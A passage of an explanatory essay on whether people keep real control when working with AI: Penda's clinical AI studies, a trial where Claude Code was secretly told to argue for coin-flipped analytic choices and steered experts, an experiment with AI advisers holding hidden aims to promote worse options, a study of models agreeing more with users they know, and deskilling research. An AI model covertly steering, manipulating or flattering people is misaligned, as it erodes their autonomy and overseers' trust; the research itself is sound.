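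From March onwards, the physicians found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool than among those without it. They also found 32 per cent fewer errors in taking patients' histories and 10 per cent fewer in ordering tests. The 13 per cent reduction in treatment errors meant one fewer error in every 14 visits, which implies that the physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without the tool.

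A rate that high suggests a strict standard, and the physicians often disagreed when applying it. When two of them rated the same visit, their agreement on whether it contained a treatment error was 0.22, on a scale where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. This disagreement mostly makes a difference between the groups harder to detect, without favouring either group. The bigger weakness is that the physicians judged the care from notes. AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, which make the same care look better.

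Eight days after the visit, 3.8 per cent of patients in the group with the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Penda had no answer from about 60 per cent of patients. Visits with the tool took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0. OpenAI, whose model Penda was using, paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

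Penda also ran the AI silently for clinicians without the tool, to see which alerts they would have received. This comes close to the influence test proposed for the loan desk, because the same AI read both groups' notes and only one group saw the alerts. Penda counted the visits that ended with a red alert unresolved, or "left in red". At the start, the rate was 35 to 40 per cent in both groups, so seeing the alerts made almost no difference.

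Penda then fixed technical faults and began coaching its clinicians. Respected colleagues in each clinic explained the tool, managers discussed real cases, and each clinician learned how her left-in-red rate ranked among her peers. The rate fell to 20 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed at about 40 per cent in the other. The reduction in treatment errors was 4 per cent in the first month, which could have been chance, and 13 per cent afterwards. So the AI gained most of its influence when managers started to care whether clinicians heeded it, though the technical repairs probably helped too.

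A ranking like this puts pressure on clinicians' right to refuse the AI's advice, because it counts a considered refusal as a failure. The pressure is far milder than the threat of prosecution that doctors face if they depart from NarxCare. When a clinician left a red alert about the diagnosis unresolved, the physicians who rated the visits found a diagnostic error in 46 per cent of cases, so she may have been right to leave it in the other 54 per cent. Red alerts did indicate worse care on average, since the physicians found diagnostic errors in only about 20 per cent of visits that ended in green. But they also found treatment errors in a third of the visits where the AI raised no alert about the treatment.

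By the end, the most compliant tenth of clinicians left no visits in red. This may be because they were excellent clinicians or because they kept editing until the pop-up went away.

### Did the clinicians learn?

Penda also counted the visits in which the AI's first comment on any part of the notes was red. The clinician writes that part before she sees the comment, so the count gives some indication of what she does unprompted. Over the study, the share of such visits fell from 45 to 35 per cent in the group with the tool and stayed between 45 and 50 per cent in the group without it. Korom and colleagues take this as a sign that clinicians had learned to avoid common mistakes.

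The comparison group rules out the possibility that the rate fell merely because Penda made the AI more lenient. The same AI checked both groups, so the rate would have fallen in both. The rate also fell for alerts about the patient's history alone, which comes first in a visit. Improvement within a single visit therefore cannot fully explain the drop. A clinician who fixes the history after an early alert might also write a better diagnosis later in that visit, which would lower the count without any lasting change in her.

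So the clinicians did change, but it is harder to say what they learned. The AI checks only what they type, so a clinician who learns to enter the pulse before leaving the page will get fewer red alerts without having become better at diagnosis. Longer notes can't fully explain the improvement, since the typical note grew by about 100 characters in one group and 90 in the other, but clinicians with the tool may have learned which details it checks for. Penda was also coaching them to write their notes during the visit instead of afterwards, which may account for some of the improvement.

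Clinicians could still plausibly learn from the alerts, which reach them in seconds, because they get little other feedback in primary care and some of that feedback is misleading. Patients who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere than patients who had received only appropriate ones (7.9 against 12.3 per cent), presumably because they had got what they came for. A clinician who judged her prescribing by patients' satisfaction would therefore learn the wrong lesson. Eight of the staff Obong'o and colleagues interviewed about the first version also said it had helped them learn.

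A test with the AI switched off, like the one proposed for Dana, would settle this question, but Korom and colleagues didn't run one. Ten weeks is also too short to show whether clinicians who are always checked eventually become less careful, a worry raised by a study of endoscopists.

### What the randomized trial found

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (*Nature Medicine*, June 2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues tested whether patients did better when clinicians used AI Consult. The trial ran from April to July 2025 and enrolled 9,691 patients. Researchers randomly assigned 52 clinical officers to work with AI Consult and 51 to work without it, and offered no incentive to follow its advice. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning the patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or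 suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. The physicians who classified these events did not know which group the patient was in.

Treatment failed slightly more often with the tool (102 of 4,693 patients, or 2.2 per cent) than without it (94 of 4,654, or 2.0 per cent). These raw counts give an odds ratio of 1.08, where a ratio below 1 means that the odds of failure were lower with the tool. The main analysis, however, gave an adjusted odds ratio of 0.77, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.55 to 1.08.

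The two figures can point in different directions because the groups were spread unevenly over the clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. An invented example with two clinics shows the effect:

| | Failures without the tool | Failures with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 12 of 200 (6.0%) | 36 of 800 (4.5%) |
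| Clinic with healthier patients | 16 of 800 (2.0%) | 3 of 200 (1.5%) |
| Both together | 28 of 1,000 (2.8%) | 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) |

The tool reduces failures by a quarter in each clinic, but it looks harmful in the combined total because most of the patients seen with the tool were at the clinic where more patients do badly anyway. The trial's statistical model allows for such differences between clinics, and for differences between officers. Its estimates favoured the tool in 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it may seem because this kind of model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average.

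The adjusted figure is the fairer comparison, but it doesn't show that the tool works, because the interval runs from a substantial benefit to a slight harm. NPR reports the result as a 23 per cent decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, and readers could easily miss that the raw count was eight failures higher with the tool. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a fall from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial is therefore good evidence against a very large benefit, but it provides little evidence about whether there is a small one.

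Clinical officers with the tool wrote better notes. Experts who reviewed 2,000 visits gave them higher ratings for the diagnosis, the treatment plan and completeness, with adjusted odds ratios of about 1.7 for each. Agweyu and colleagues see this as strong evidence of better care. But the experts were again judging notes. The trial found no clear difference in whether officers actually prescribed antibiotics correctly for fever, gave malaria drugs without a positive test, or started treatment for high blood pressure, although some of these comparisons involved few patients. Spending on antibiotics did fall by about 15 US cents per patient, more than the 4 cents the AI cost to run.

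Two features of the trial may have made the tool look less effective than it is. Penda's officers could use the first version throughout 2024, and the trial began four days after the earlier study ended, so some of those who worked without the tool had probably already learned from it. The trial also left out the incentives that were in place when officers began ignoring alerts less often.

### A thousand red alerts

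The trial's most direct evidence on control comes from 1,000 red alerts. For each one, experts judged whether the AI's advice was safe and appropriate, how far the clinical officer had followed it, and whether the officer's response was justified. They rated 918 pieces of advice, about 92 per cent, as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate.

| Experts' view of the advice | Followed fully | Followed partly | Not followed |
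|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and appropriate (918) | 180 | 532 | 206 |
| Neutral (40) | 6 | 25 | 9 |
| Unsafe or inappropriate (42) | 9 | 16 | 17 |
| All (1,000) | 195 | 573 | 232 |

The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5 per cent of cases, partly in 57.3 per cent and not at all in 23.2 per cent. They clearly had control over their decisions, since they departed from the advice at least in part four times out of five and faced no consequences for it. By comparison, Dana in December overrides her AI once in a hundred files.

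The officers did not always use that control well. They rejected unsafe advice outright 40 per cent of the time and safe advice 22 per cent of the time, so they could tell the two apart to some extent. But they fully followed about a fifth of each. These percentages are rough because there were only 42 unsafe cases, though the officers clearly passed up far more pieces of safe advice than unsafe advice. Their main problem was under-reliance, whereas most warnings about human oversight concern people who agree too readily.

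The experts were harsher still, finding the officer's response justified in only 284 of the 1,000 cases (28.4 per cent). They approved of 180 of the 195 responses that followed the advice fully, 86 of the 573 that followed it partly, and 18 of the 232 that did not follow it.

This doesn't mean that the officers made a clinical mistake in 72 per cent of cases. The experts had read the AI's advice before they judged the responses, and they approved of almost everyone who followed it and hardly anyone who didn't, so "justified" may partly have meant "agreed with the AI". A fairer test would show other experts the same notes without the advice and ask what they would have done. Officers may also have had reasons they didn't record in the notes, such as a patient being unable to pay for another test.

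Safe advice is not always worth the time. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour. She found the AI's recommendations helpful about half the time and seldom wrong. An officer with ten minutes per patient could sensibly act on the most important part of an alert and leave the rest. This might explain many of the 573 partial responses, but it is a weaker excuse for the 130 cases in which an officer ignored advice that the experts considered definitely safe and appropriate.

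In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, one of the trial's researchers, says that the tool fitted into clinical work "without undermining patient trust or clinician autonomy". The officers were free to disregard its advice and clearly did, which is evidence of control but not of autonomy, because nobody recorded their reasons. An officer who reads an alert, examines the patient again and disagrees is using her judgement, but the data don't distinguish her from one who dismisses the alert unread because the waiting room is full. Penda could begin to tell them apart by asking for a one-line reason whenever someone leaves an alert in red, and by no longer counting the alert against them in the rankings when the reason is good.

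## Do people who hold the final say really decide?

Penda's clinical officers wrote down their own plan before the AI commented on it, and they often departed from its advice. Many professionals now work in the opposite order. An AI agent loads the data, writes the code and suggests how to proceed, and the person signs the result. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption that experts working this way "still make the decisions that matter".

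In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (October 2026), Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin report a randomized trial of that assumption. They work at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme, and they tested the company's own coding agent, Claude Code.

### A coin flip behind each decision

The 50 participants practised causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what a programme or treatment has changed. Each played the lead analyst for Greenfields, an invented farming cooperative that subsidises an advisory service for its members. The analyst received data on the farms, estimated how much the service raised productivity, and recommended either extending it to every farm or ending it. According to 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the trial, the cooperative's board had set the threshold at a gain of about 3 to 4 per cent.

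The work took about an hour and involved five decisions. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| What to measure | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| How to compare farms | Compare their levels, adjusting for other differences | Compare how much they changed over time |
| Which farms to assess | The full membership | Only the farms enrolled in the service |
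| How to weight them | By production | Every farm equally |
| What to recommend | Extend the service | End it |

A competent analyst could defend either option in each row. For every participant and every decision, a coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent received a hidden instruction to argue for it. KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the trial, adds that the agent had to stay honest, leave the data unaltered and change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the participants suspected that the agent had instructions to favour one option.

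Neither option is wrong, so nobody can score these analysts on appropriate reliance. But the trial measures influence, in the way proposed for Dana's closed loan files. Dana could defend a high influence score by pointing out that her AI is usually right, but the analysts can't because a coin flip determined the advice they received.

### From 86 per cent to 72 points

On the four analytical decisions, participants chose the agent's option 86 per cent of the time. Someone who ignored the agent would still match it half the time, so 86 per cent overstates its effect. The effect is how much more often people chose an option when the agent favoured it than when the agent favoured the alternative.

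Fifty people making four decisions each gives 200 decisions. Suppose the coin made the agent favour option A in half of them and option B in the other half, and people followed the agent equally often in both directions. When the agent favoured A, 86 of the 100 decisions would go to A. When it favoured B, 86 would go to B and 14 to A.

effect = 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points

If nobody picked an option to defy the agent, the 72 means that on 72 of every 100 decisions the analyst would have taken whichever side the coin gave the agent. On the other 28 she would have chosen the same option regardless, and the agent happened to be on her side in half of those. Those 14 matches plus the 72 make up the 86. Claude Code reached this influence of 72 points in an hour, close to the 75 that Dana's AI took a year to reach in the invented example.

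The agent's effect on the final recommendation was much smaller, at 17 points, and uncertain (p = 0.069). If the agent had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least that large about seven times in 100. But in an exploratory analysis, the four coin flips behind the analytical decisions correctly predicted 82 per cent of the recommendations, compared with 61 per cent for always guessing the more common one. By giving way on technical details, the analysts may therefore also have given up some control over the recommendation.

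An invented case shows how this can happen. Suppose farms that use the service harvest 6 per cent more per hectare but spend more on fertiliser, so their yield per unit of cost is only 1 per cent higher. An analyst who measures yield per hectare finds that the gain clears the board's threshold and recommends extending the service, while one who measures yield per unit of cost recommends ending it. Nobody has to pressure either analyst when they make the recommendation. The 82 per cent figure should still be treated with some caution, because Herdagdelen and colleagues had not planned this analysis in advance, and a pattern found in 50 recommendations may be weaker in the next 50.

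Changing the method doesn't always change the conclusion, either. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and OpenAI's agent Codex each analyse 20 times whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. When they prompted the agents to take an anti-immigration view, the agents chose different methods, but their overall estimates and verdicts didn't shift. So an agent that influences an analyst's methods changes her conclusion only if different methods give different answers on the same data. Turner, who analyses data himself, wants to be able to explain how his conclusions would change under other methods before he puts his name to them. At Greenfields, that check would have shown an analyst how much her conclusions depended on choices she had barely considered.

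### People who already had a view

KIberblick reports that on 77 per cent of the decisions, the agent stated its side before the participant had taken one. Many participants probably had no opinion yet, so the agent may mostly have supplied an opinion where there was none.

That explanation doesn't cover people who had already taken a side. Herdagdelen and colleagues found that these people were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent favoured the other option than when it favoured theirs. According to KIberblick, they switched 60 per cent of the time when the agent disagreed, which implies about 7 per cent when it agreed. The result probably rests on only a few dozen decisions, because the agent usually spoke first, but a difference this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001).

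There is nothing wrong with changing your mind after a good argument. In this trial, though, a coin flip determined whether each participant heard an argument for or against her view.

### Persuaded, or carried along?

An analyst in the trial could reasonably say that she lost nothing. Both options were sound, the agent told her no lies, and she adopted an argument because it convinced her, as she might have done with a colleague's. Participants could also recall most of their decisions accurately, so they hadn't signed blindly. The agent also seems to have improved the work. 凤凰网 reports that 55 per cent of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in their method or code, compared with 6 per cent of those done with it. The median times were 90 minutes without AI and 65 with it. The coin flips determined the agent's opinions, not who had access to the agent, so this comparison is weaker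 evidence than the main result, but the gap is very wide.

This defence is weakened because many participants did little to suggest they had been persuaded. On 39 per cent of the decisions, they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, so they mostly heard one side. A person who hears only one of two equally good cases has a reason for her choice but hasn't compared the options. That hardly matters when she is choosing between two similar hotels, but at Greenfields the choice could decide whether farms kept the service. Working out which measure suits the cooperative would also be a large part of an expert's job there.

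She also had no way of knowing that both options were sound. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about financial or emotional decisions. Some advisers had a hidden aim of promoting a worse option. They multiplied the odds that people would prefer it by roughly five to eight, and at least three-quarters of participants still called them helpful. An analyst who judges advice by how helpful it feels would have trouble telling Claude Code's honest case from a dishonest one.

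The opposite account is that a random preference settled the analysis without the experts noticing. It is fair to say that the preference settled most of the analytical decisions. The evidence that the experts didn't notice comes from what they said afterwards. Fifty-two per cent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When justifying their choices, 77 per cent of participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes nearly word for word, but only 15 per cent mentioned the agent in any answer. Those who had followed the agent's side every time were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

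This is suggestive, but people justifying a decision normally give their reasons, not the source of those reasons. An analyst who had learned the same argument from a textbook probably wouldn't mention the textbook. 48 per cent did not call the recommendation more their own, so some of them may have known that they were going along with the agent. None of the participants knew that the agent would have argued just as firmly for the opposite if the coin had landed the other way, since the researchers had hidden this from them.

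Herdagdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or just went along. One way to find out would be to show each analyst the best case for the other option after the task and ask whether she would still make the same choice. An analyst with good reasons of her own would be able to answer that case. Whether she was persuaded matters much more for her autonomy than for her control. Either way, the agent's side determined most of the analysis, although she could have overruled it at any point.

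### Would a colleague have had the same effect?

The trial had no group that worked with a human adviser, so it can't show whether an AI has more influence than a person would. Even before AI, experts missed influences on their judgement. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The false prices swayed the agents, who had seven to nine years of experience on average, as much as they swayed students. The students admitted this influence, while most of the agents insisted that they had relied on the property and their professional judgement.

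Experts don't defer to everything an AI produces, either. DIW Berlin's *KI-Diagnose überzeugt Hausärzt\*innen weniger als ein gleichwertiger Schnelltest* (2026) found, in an experiment with 372 Danish general practitioners, that an AI diagnosis changed doctors' estimates of the risk of a urinary tract infection less than an equivalent rapid test. Those doctors were judging a familiar problem with one extra piece of information, whereas the Greenfields analysts were new to farming and the agent was doing much of the work.

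Scale is a clearer difference between an agent and a colleague. When the researchers ran Claude Code without assigning it a side, it chose the same five options in 91 per cent of runs. In ordinary use no one assigns it a side at random, so ten teams that rely on it may reach the same conclusion and mistake it for ten independent confirmations. 凤凰网 reports that the researchers warn of such a false consensus. The danger may depend on the task. Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code's methods varied at least as much as those of human teams, but in their study it ran about 53 statistical models per attempt, whereas the Greenfields analysis called for one choice at each step.

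### How far the result extends

An ordinary agent has preferences but isn't instructed to argue for them, so 72 points may overstate its influence in everyday use. The data were also synthetic, no real farm stood to lose anything, and someone who had worked at a cooperative for ten years would probably know whether its members are short of land or of money.

The sample was also less senior than the word "experts" suggests, since almost a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. Neither experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the agent's effect, but a trial of 50 people can detect only large differences. Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, report a more encouraging result from 20 professionals who used an agent for a data-science hiring test. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but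 were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often accepted slower progress to scrutinise the agent's work. The two findings are compatible because expertise helps people spot bad work, and none of the options in the Greenfields decisions was bad.

Herdagdelen and colleagues registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had begun, so it doesn't fully protect against researchers choosing whichever analysis gives the most striking result. A 72-point effect would be hard to produce that way, but the late registration matters more for a borderline result such as the one on recommendations.

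### Losing "I don't know"

Someone with the right to decide also has the right to postpone the decision. Dana, for example, can put an application on hold until she has called the applicant. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether people still say they don't know when an AI offers them an answer. Unlike the Greenfields decisions, the questions in the study had right answers, and the AI's answers were nearly always wrong.

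In five experiments published in July 2026, researchers asked 3,132 online participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that rarely appear in online text so that the language model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, would make up answers.

In the first experiment, people without AI declined 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers repeated the experiment with stored wrong answers. In the repeat, the figures were 44 and 3 per cent.

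The other three experiments added financial incentives for half the participants, who gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. All figures in the table are percentages of questions.

| Experiment | Money at stake | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Right, without AI | Right, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule explained once | No | 17 | 1 | 28 | 10 |
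| | Yes | 21 | 2 | 33 | 17 |
| Reminder at every question | No | 32 | 2 | 28 | 11 |
| | Yes | 41 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| Reminder, and AI advice appears unasked | No | 35 | 1 | 27 | 7 |
| | Yes | 39 | 7 | 27 | 14 |

Without money at stake, people with AI were right about a third as often as people without it (9.2 against 27.5 per cent across the three experiments). People with AI must have given up right answers they knew or could have reached, because merely answering questions they would otherwise have skipped would have added mistakes without reducing the number of right answers. Yet they were much more confident in the only experiment that measured confidence, which explained the payment rule just once. Without money at stake, confidence averaged 76 out of 100 with AI and 30 without it. With money at stake, the averages were 74 and 38.

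The money helped a little. It made people consult the AI less often and raised their share of right answers by 5 to 7 points when AI was available. In one of the experiments with reminders, they consulted it on an average of 4.5 questions out of six, down from 5.3 without the money. In both experiments with reminders, the money also made people decline about 6 points more often. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted that AI would weaken this effect on declining, but found no sign that it did. Still, people with AI and money at stake declined far less often than people with neither. In the first of these experiments, the payment rule would have cost the average person about 3 cents over six questions without AI and 36 cents with it. These amounts are small, but the basic payment was only 30 pence.

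Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was usually wrong, the collapse can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. That holds for the result but less clearly for the participants, who didn't know how bad the advice was and may have had good experiences with AI. Stronger models that the researchers tried on the same questions were often right about all but the hardest one. Somebody who doesn't know the colour of a turtle and gets an answer from a usually dependable source has some reason to give it. Whether people would decline to answer so rarely with an AI that is usually right remains untested, but declining less would then often be an improvement. The lost right answers are more worrying, because the people who lost them had something better to go on than the AI.

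### What one session can show

These experiments show that deference doesn't require months of habit. Dana's decline took a year, but the Greenfields analysts and the film viewers deferred heavily from the start. A bank that waits a year to measure influence may therefore miss most of the effect.

One session can't show whether the effect would grow or fade, and the answer probably differs between the two kinds of task. The film viewers never learned that the AI was wrong. If someone had told them after each question, many would presumably have stopped asking it by the fourth. Analysts at Greenfields would get no such feedback, because neither option ever turns out to be a mistake. An analyst could follow the agent's preferences for years without a bad result to make her reconsider, and might come to regard them as standard practice. But she would also learn about farming, which might give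 her firmer views of her own. Researchers could test which effect is stronger by giving the same analysts a new project every month for a year, with new coin flips each time.

They would also have to let the agent change. The Scholarly Kitchen's *When Your AI Knows You Too Well* (2026) describes a study that tested five language models using two weeks of conversations from 38 people. The models often agreed more with users they had information about, and for three of the five, condensed user profiles raised agreement most. One model showed no significant change. An agent that remembers an analyst might therefore steer her less in its tenth month than in its first only because it had begun to repeat her opinions. Her influence score would fall, but she would have lost a source of objections.

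If Claude Code had learned from the Greenfields analysts, it would have recorded their choices as expert judgements, including the 72% that were decided by a coin toss.

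## Do people keep the skill to judge the AI's work?

The Greenfields analysts followed the agent within an hour, too soon for any of them to have lost a skill. When people use a system for years, they may also become less able to judge when to disagree with it. Dana can override her AI at any time, but to notice that a recommendation is wrong, she has to be able to judge the file herself. Without that ability, she could still override the AI, but she would be guessing when to do it.

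### From less practice to more deference

Dana's hypothetical test scores show how this can happen. In a yes-or-no decision, every override either corrects a mistake by the AI or changes a right answer to a wrong one. In the first quarter, Dana overrode the AI 25 times, and together they judged 5 more files correctly than the AI did alone, so 15 of her overrides were right and 10 were wrong. The same calculation works for the other quarters.

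| Quarter | Dana's score with the AI off | AI's mistakes in 100 files | Mistakes Dana caught | Right answers she spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78 | 25 | 15 (60%) | 10 |
| 2 | 76 | 21 | 8 (38%) | 5 |
| 3 | 73 | 17 | 3 (18%) | 2 |
| 4 | 70 | 14 | 0 (0%) | 1 |

Because the AI is usually right about ordinary files, Dana skims them and makes fewer complete judgements of her own. After some months she is slower to notice when a bank statement looks odd, so a wrong recommendation no longer strikes her as wrong. She then overrides the AI less often, so she gets even less practice and the cycle continues.

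Dana's growing deference is also sensible. By the fourth quarter, the AI's score is 16 points higher than hers. Suppose she judged every file herself and disagreed with the AI on 24. The AI would be right on 20 of those and Dana on 4. Unless she can tell which four, she does best by following the AI on all 24. A manager who told her to be more sceptical would make the bank's lending worse, because most of her extra overrides would be mistakes. She would first need to regain her skill, and the job no longer gives her much chance to do that.

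Part of the fall in the table could have a different cause, since the mistakes that remain as an AI improves may be ones that almost anyone would miss. Her falling score with the AI off is clearer evidence of deskilling, the loss of unaided ability through use of the AI.

### Endoscopists in three countries

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen while she looks. The usual measure of her skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma.

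Four Polish centres introduced such an AI in late 2021 and switched it on or off according to the date. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648). The fall (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points) remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years of experience.

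On days with AI, the doctors' adenoma detection rate was 25.3 per cent, 2.9 points higher than on days without it. A hospital that compared only these two rates would conclude that the tool helped, although the same doctors had a rate of 28.4 per cent before they had it. The difference between 28.4 and 25.3 could be due to chance. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the same kind of comparison has inflated the benefits found in randomized trials of such tools, because the doctors who worked without AI in those trials may also have been using it on other days.

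But other things changed besides the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres had room for more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may look less carefully, but there was no record of how long they spent looking. The new patients may also have differed in unrecorded ways. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), also urged caution about concluding that AI alone was responsible.

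It would be surprising if people lost a skill in three months after using it for decades. Budzyń and colleagues think the doctors may have become less motivated and less focused when the AI was off, and they cite an experiment in which endoscopists moved their eyes less while using AI. If so, the doctors had lost a habit of looking, which they could probably recover faster than a skill.

A Norwegian trial fits this explanation. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

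| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors found more polyps with the AI. Their detection rate of 36.3 per cent afterwards may reflect a change in who did the examinations rather than learning, because the three who had found the most polyps at the start did 71 per cent of the examinations in the last phase, compared with 41 per cent in the first. After adjustment for patients and doctors, the odds of finding a polyp were almost the same as before the AI (odds ratio 1.03, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93 (0.76 to 1.12). Both intervals exclude the Polish ratio of 0.69, so the trial is reasonable evidence against a lasting loss of that size.

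Pedersen and colleagues point out that they tested the Norwegian doctors after the AI was gone, whereas the Polish doctors were still using it on other days. A drop in attention might therefore have faded before the Norwegian tests. The Norwegian result is less reassuring for two reasons. The AI didn't help the experienced doctors even when it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and had little to lose. The less experienced doctors were still learning their profession over roughly two years, and without a comparison group that never had the AI, ordinary progress could have hidden some harm.

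Okumura and colleagues' *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025) covers three years at one Japanese hospital that had the AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates continued to improve, and those with low rates showed no clear change. A letter in the same journal, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), questions how reassuring this is. Doctors had found large adenomas and cancers significantly more often in the examinations without AI, and had found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate. The letter suggests that the AI draws doctors' attention to trivial growths at the expense of dangerous ones. Patients were not randomized, so the two groups may have differed, but the objection is serious because a doctor could keep her detection rate by finding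 more tiny adenomas while getting worse at finding dangerous growths.

In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) grades the Polish finding as a "signal", meaning it rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. That grade seems right if the finding is taken as evidence of a lasting loss of skill. A temporary loss of attention is more plausible, and it would still weaken control, because doctors using the AI have to find what it misses.

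### Skills that people never acquire

The endoscopists had learned to find adenomas long before they used AI, but someone who works with AI from the start of a job may never learn the skills needed to check its work.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 software developers two tasks with Trio, a programming library that none of them had used. A random half could ask an AI assistant that was able to write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, which Shen and Tamkin report as a 17 per cent difference, and was not significantly faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on debugging (finding out what is wrong with code), a skill developers need when they supervise an AI. The group without the assistant had run into more errors and had to solve them alone, which probably taught them to debug.

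Screen recordings showed six ways of using the assistant:

| What the developer did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
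| Asked a little at first, then handed everything over | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Had the AI repeatedly find errors or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The groups are tiny and the developers chose their own approach, so the most curious may have scored well for other reasons. The bottom row is still striking because its four developers spent the longest on the tasks and asked the AI many questions, but let it work out what was wrong.

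Short-term help can also reduce people's willingness to try. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomized experiments. In sessions of about 15 minutes, people worked on problems with or without an AI, and then everyone tried three more without it. In the second and largest experiment, on fractions, people who had used the AI solved 71 per cent of the final problems, compared with 77 per cent for the others. In a reading test, people who had used the AI solved 76 per cent and skipped 8 per cent, while the others solved 89 per cent and skipped 1 per cent.

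In the fractions experiment, the harm was concentrated among the 61 per cent who said they had mainly asked the AI for answers. They solved 65 per cent of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 per cent, about the same as people who never had an AI. The groups had started with similar scores, but again people chose how to use the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles, the people who requested AI help also did worse once it was gone, and they requested it more often when it cost them less.

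Fifteen minutes is too short for anyone to forget fractions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the AI changes how long people expect a problem to take, so unaided work feels harder than before. They took the AI away without warning and tested people immediately, without paying for right answers, so the effect might disappear by the next day. Or it might build up if the same thing happens every day. We can't tell which from these experiments.

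### People who learned from an AI

The strongest evidence of gain comes from a company whose staff answered customers' questions by text chat. Its AI, built from the conversations of the best support agents, suggested replies, and agents decided whether to use them. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 agents as the company introduced the AI in stages. On average, agents solved 15 per cent more problems per hour. Newer and less skilled agents became faster and better, while the most skilled gained a little speed and lost a little quality.

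Technical faults sometimes shut the AI down, which created an unplanned test of how agents worked without it. Agents were still more productive during these outages than they had been before the AI arrived, so they had evidently learned something from its suggestions. A new agent normally sees few of her best colleagues' conversations, but the AI showed her roughly what one of them would have written about the problem she was handling.

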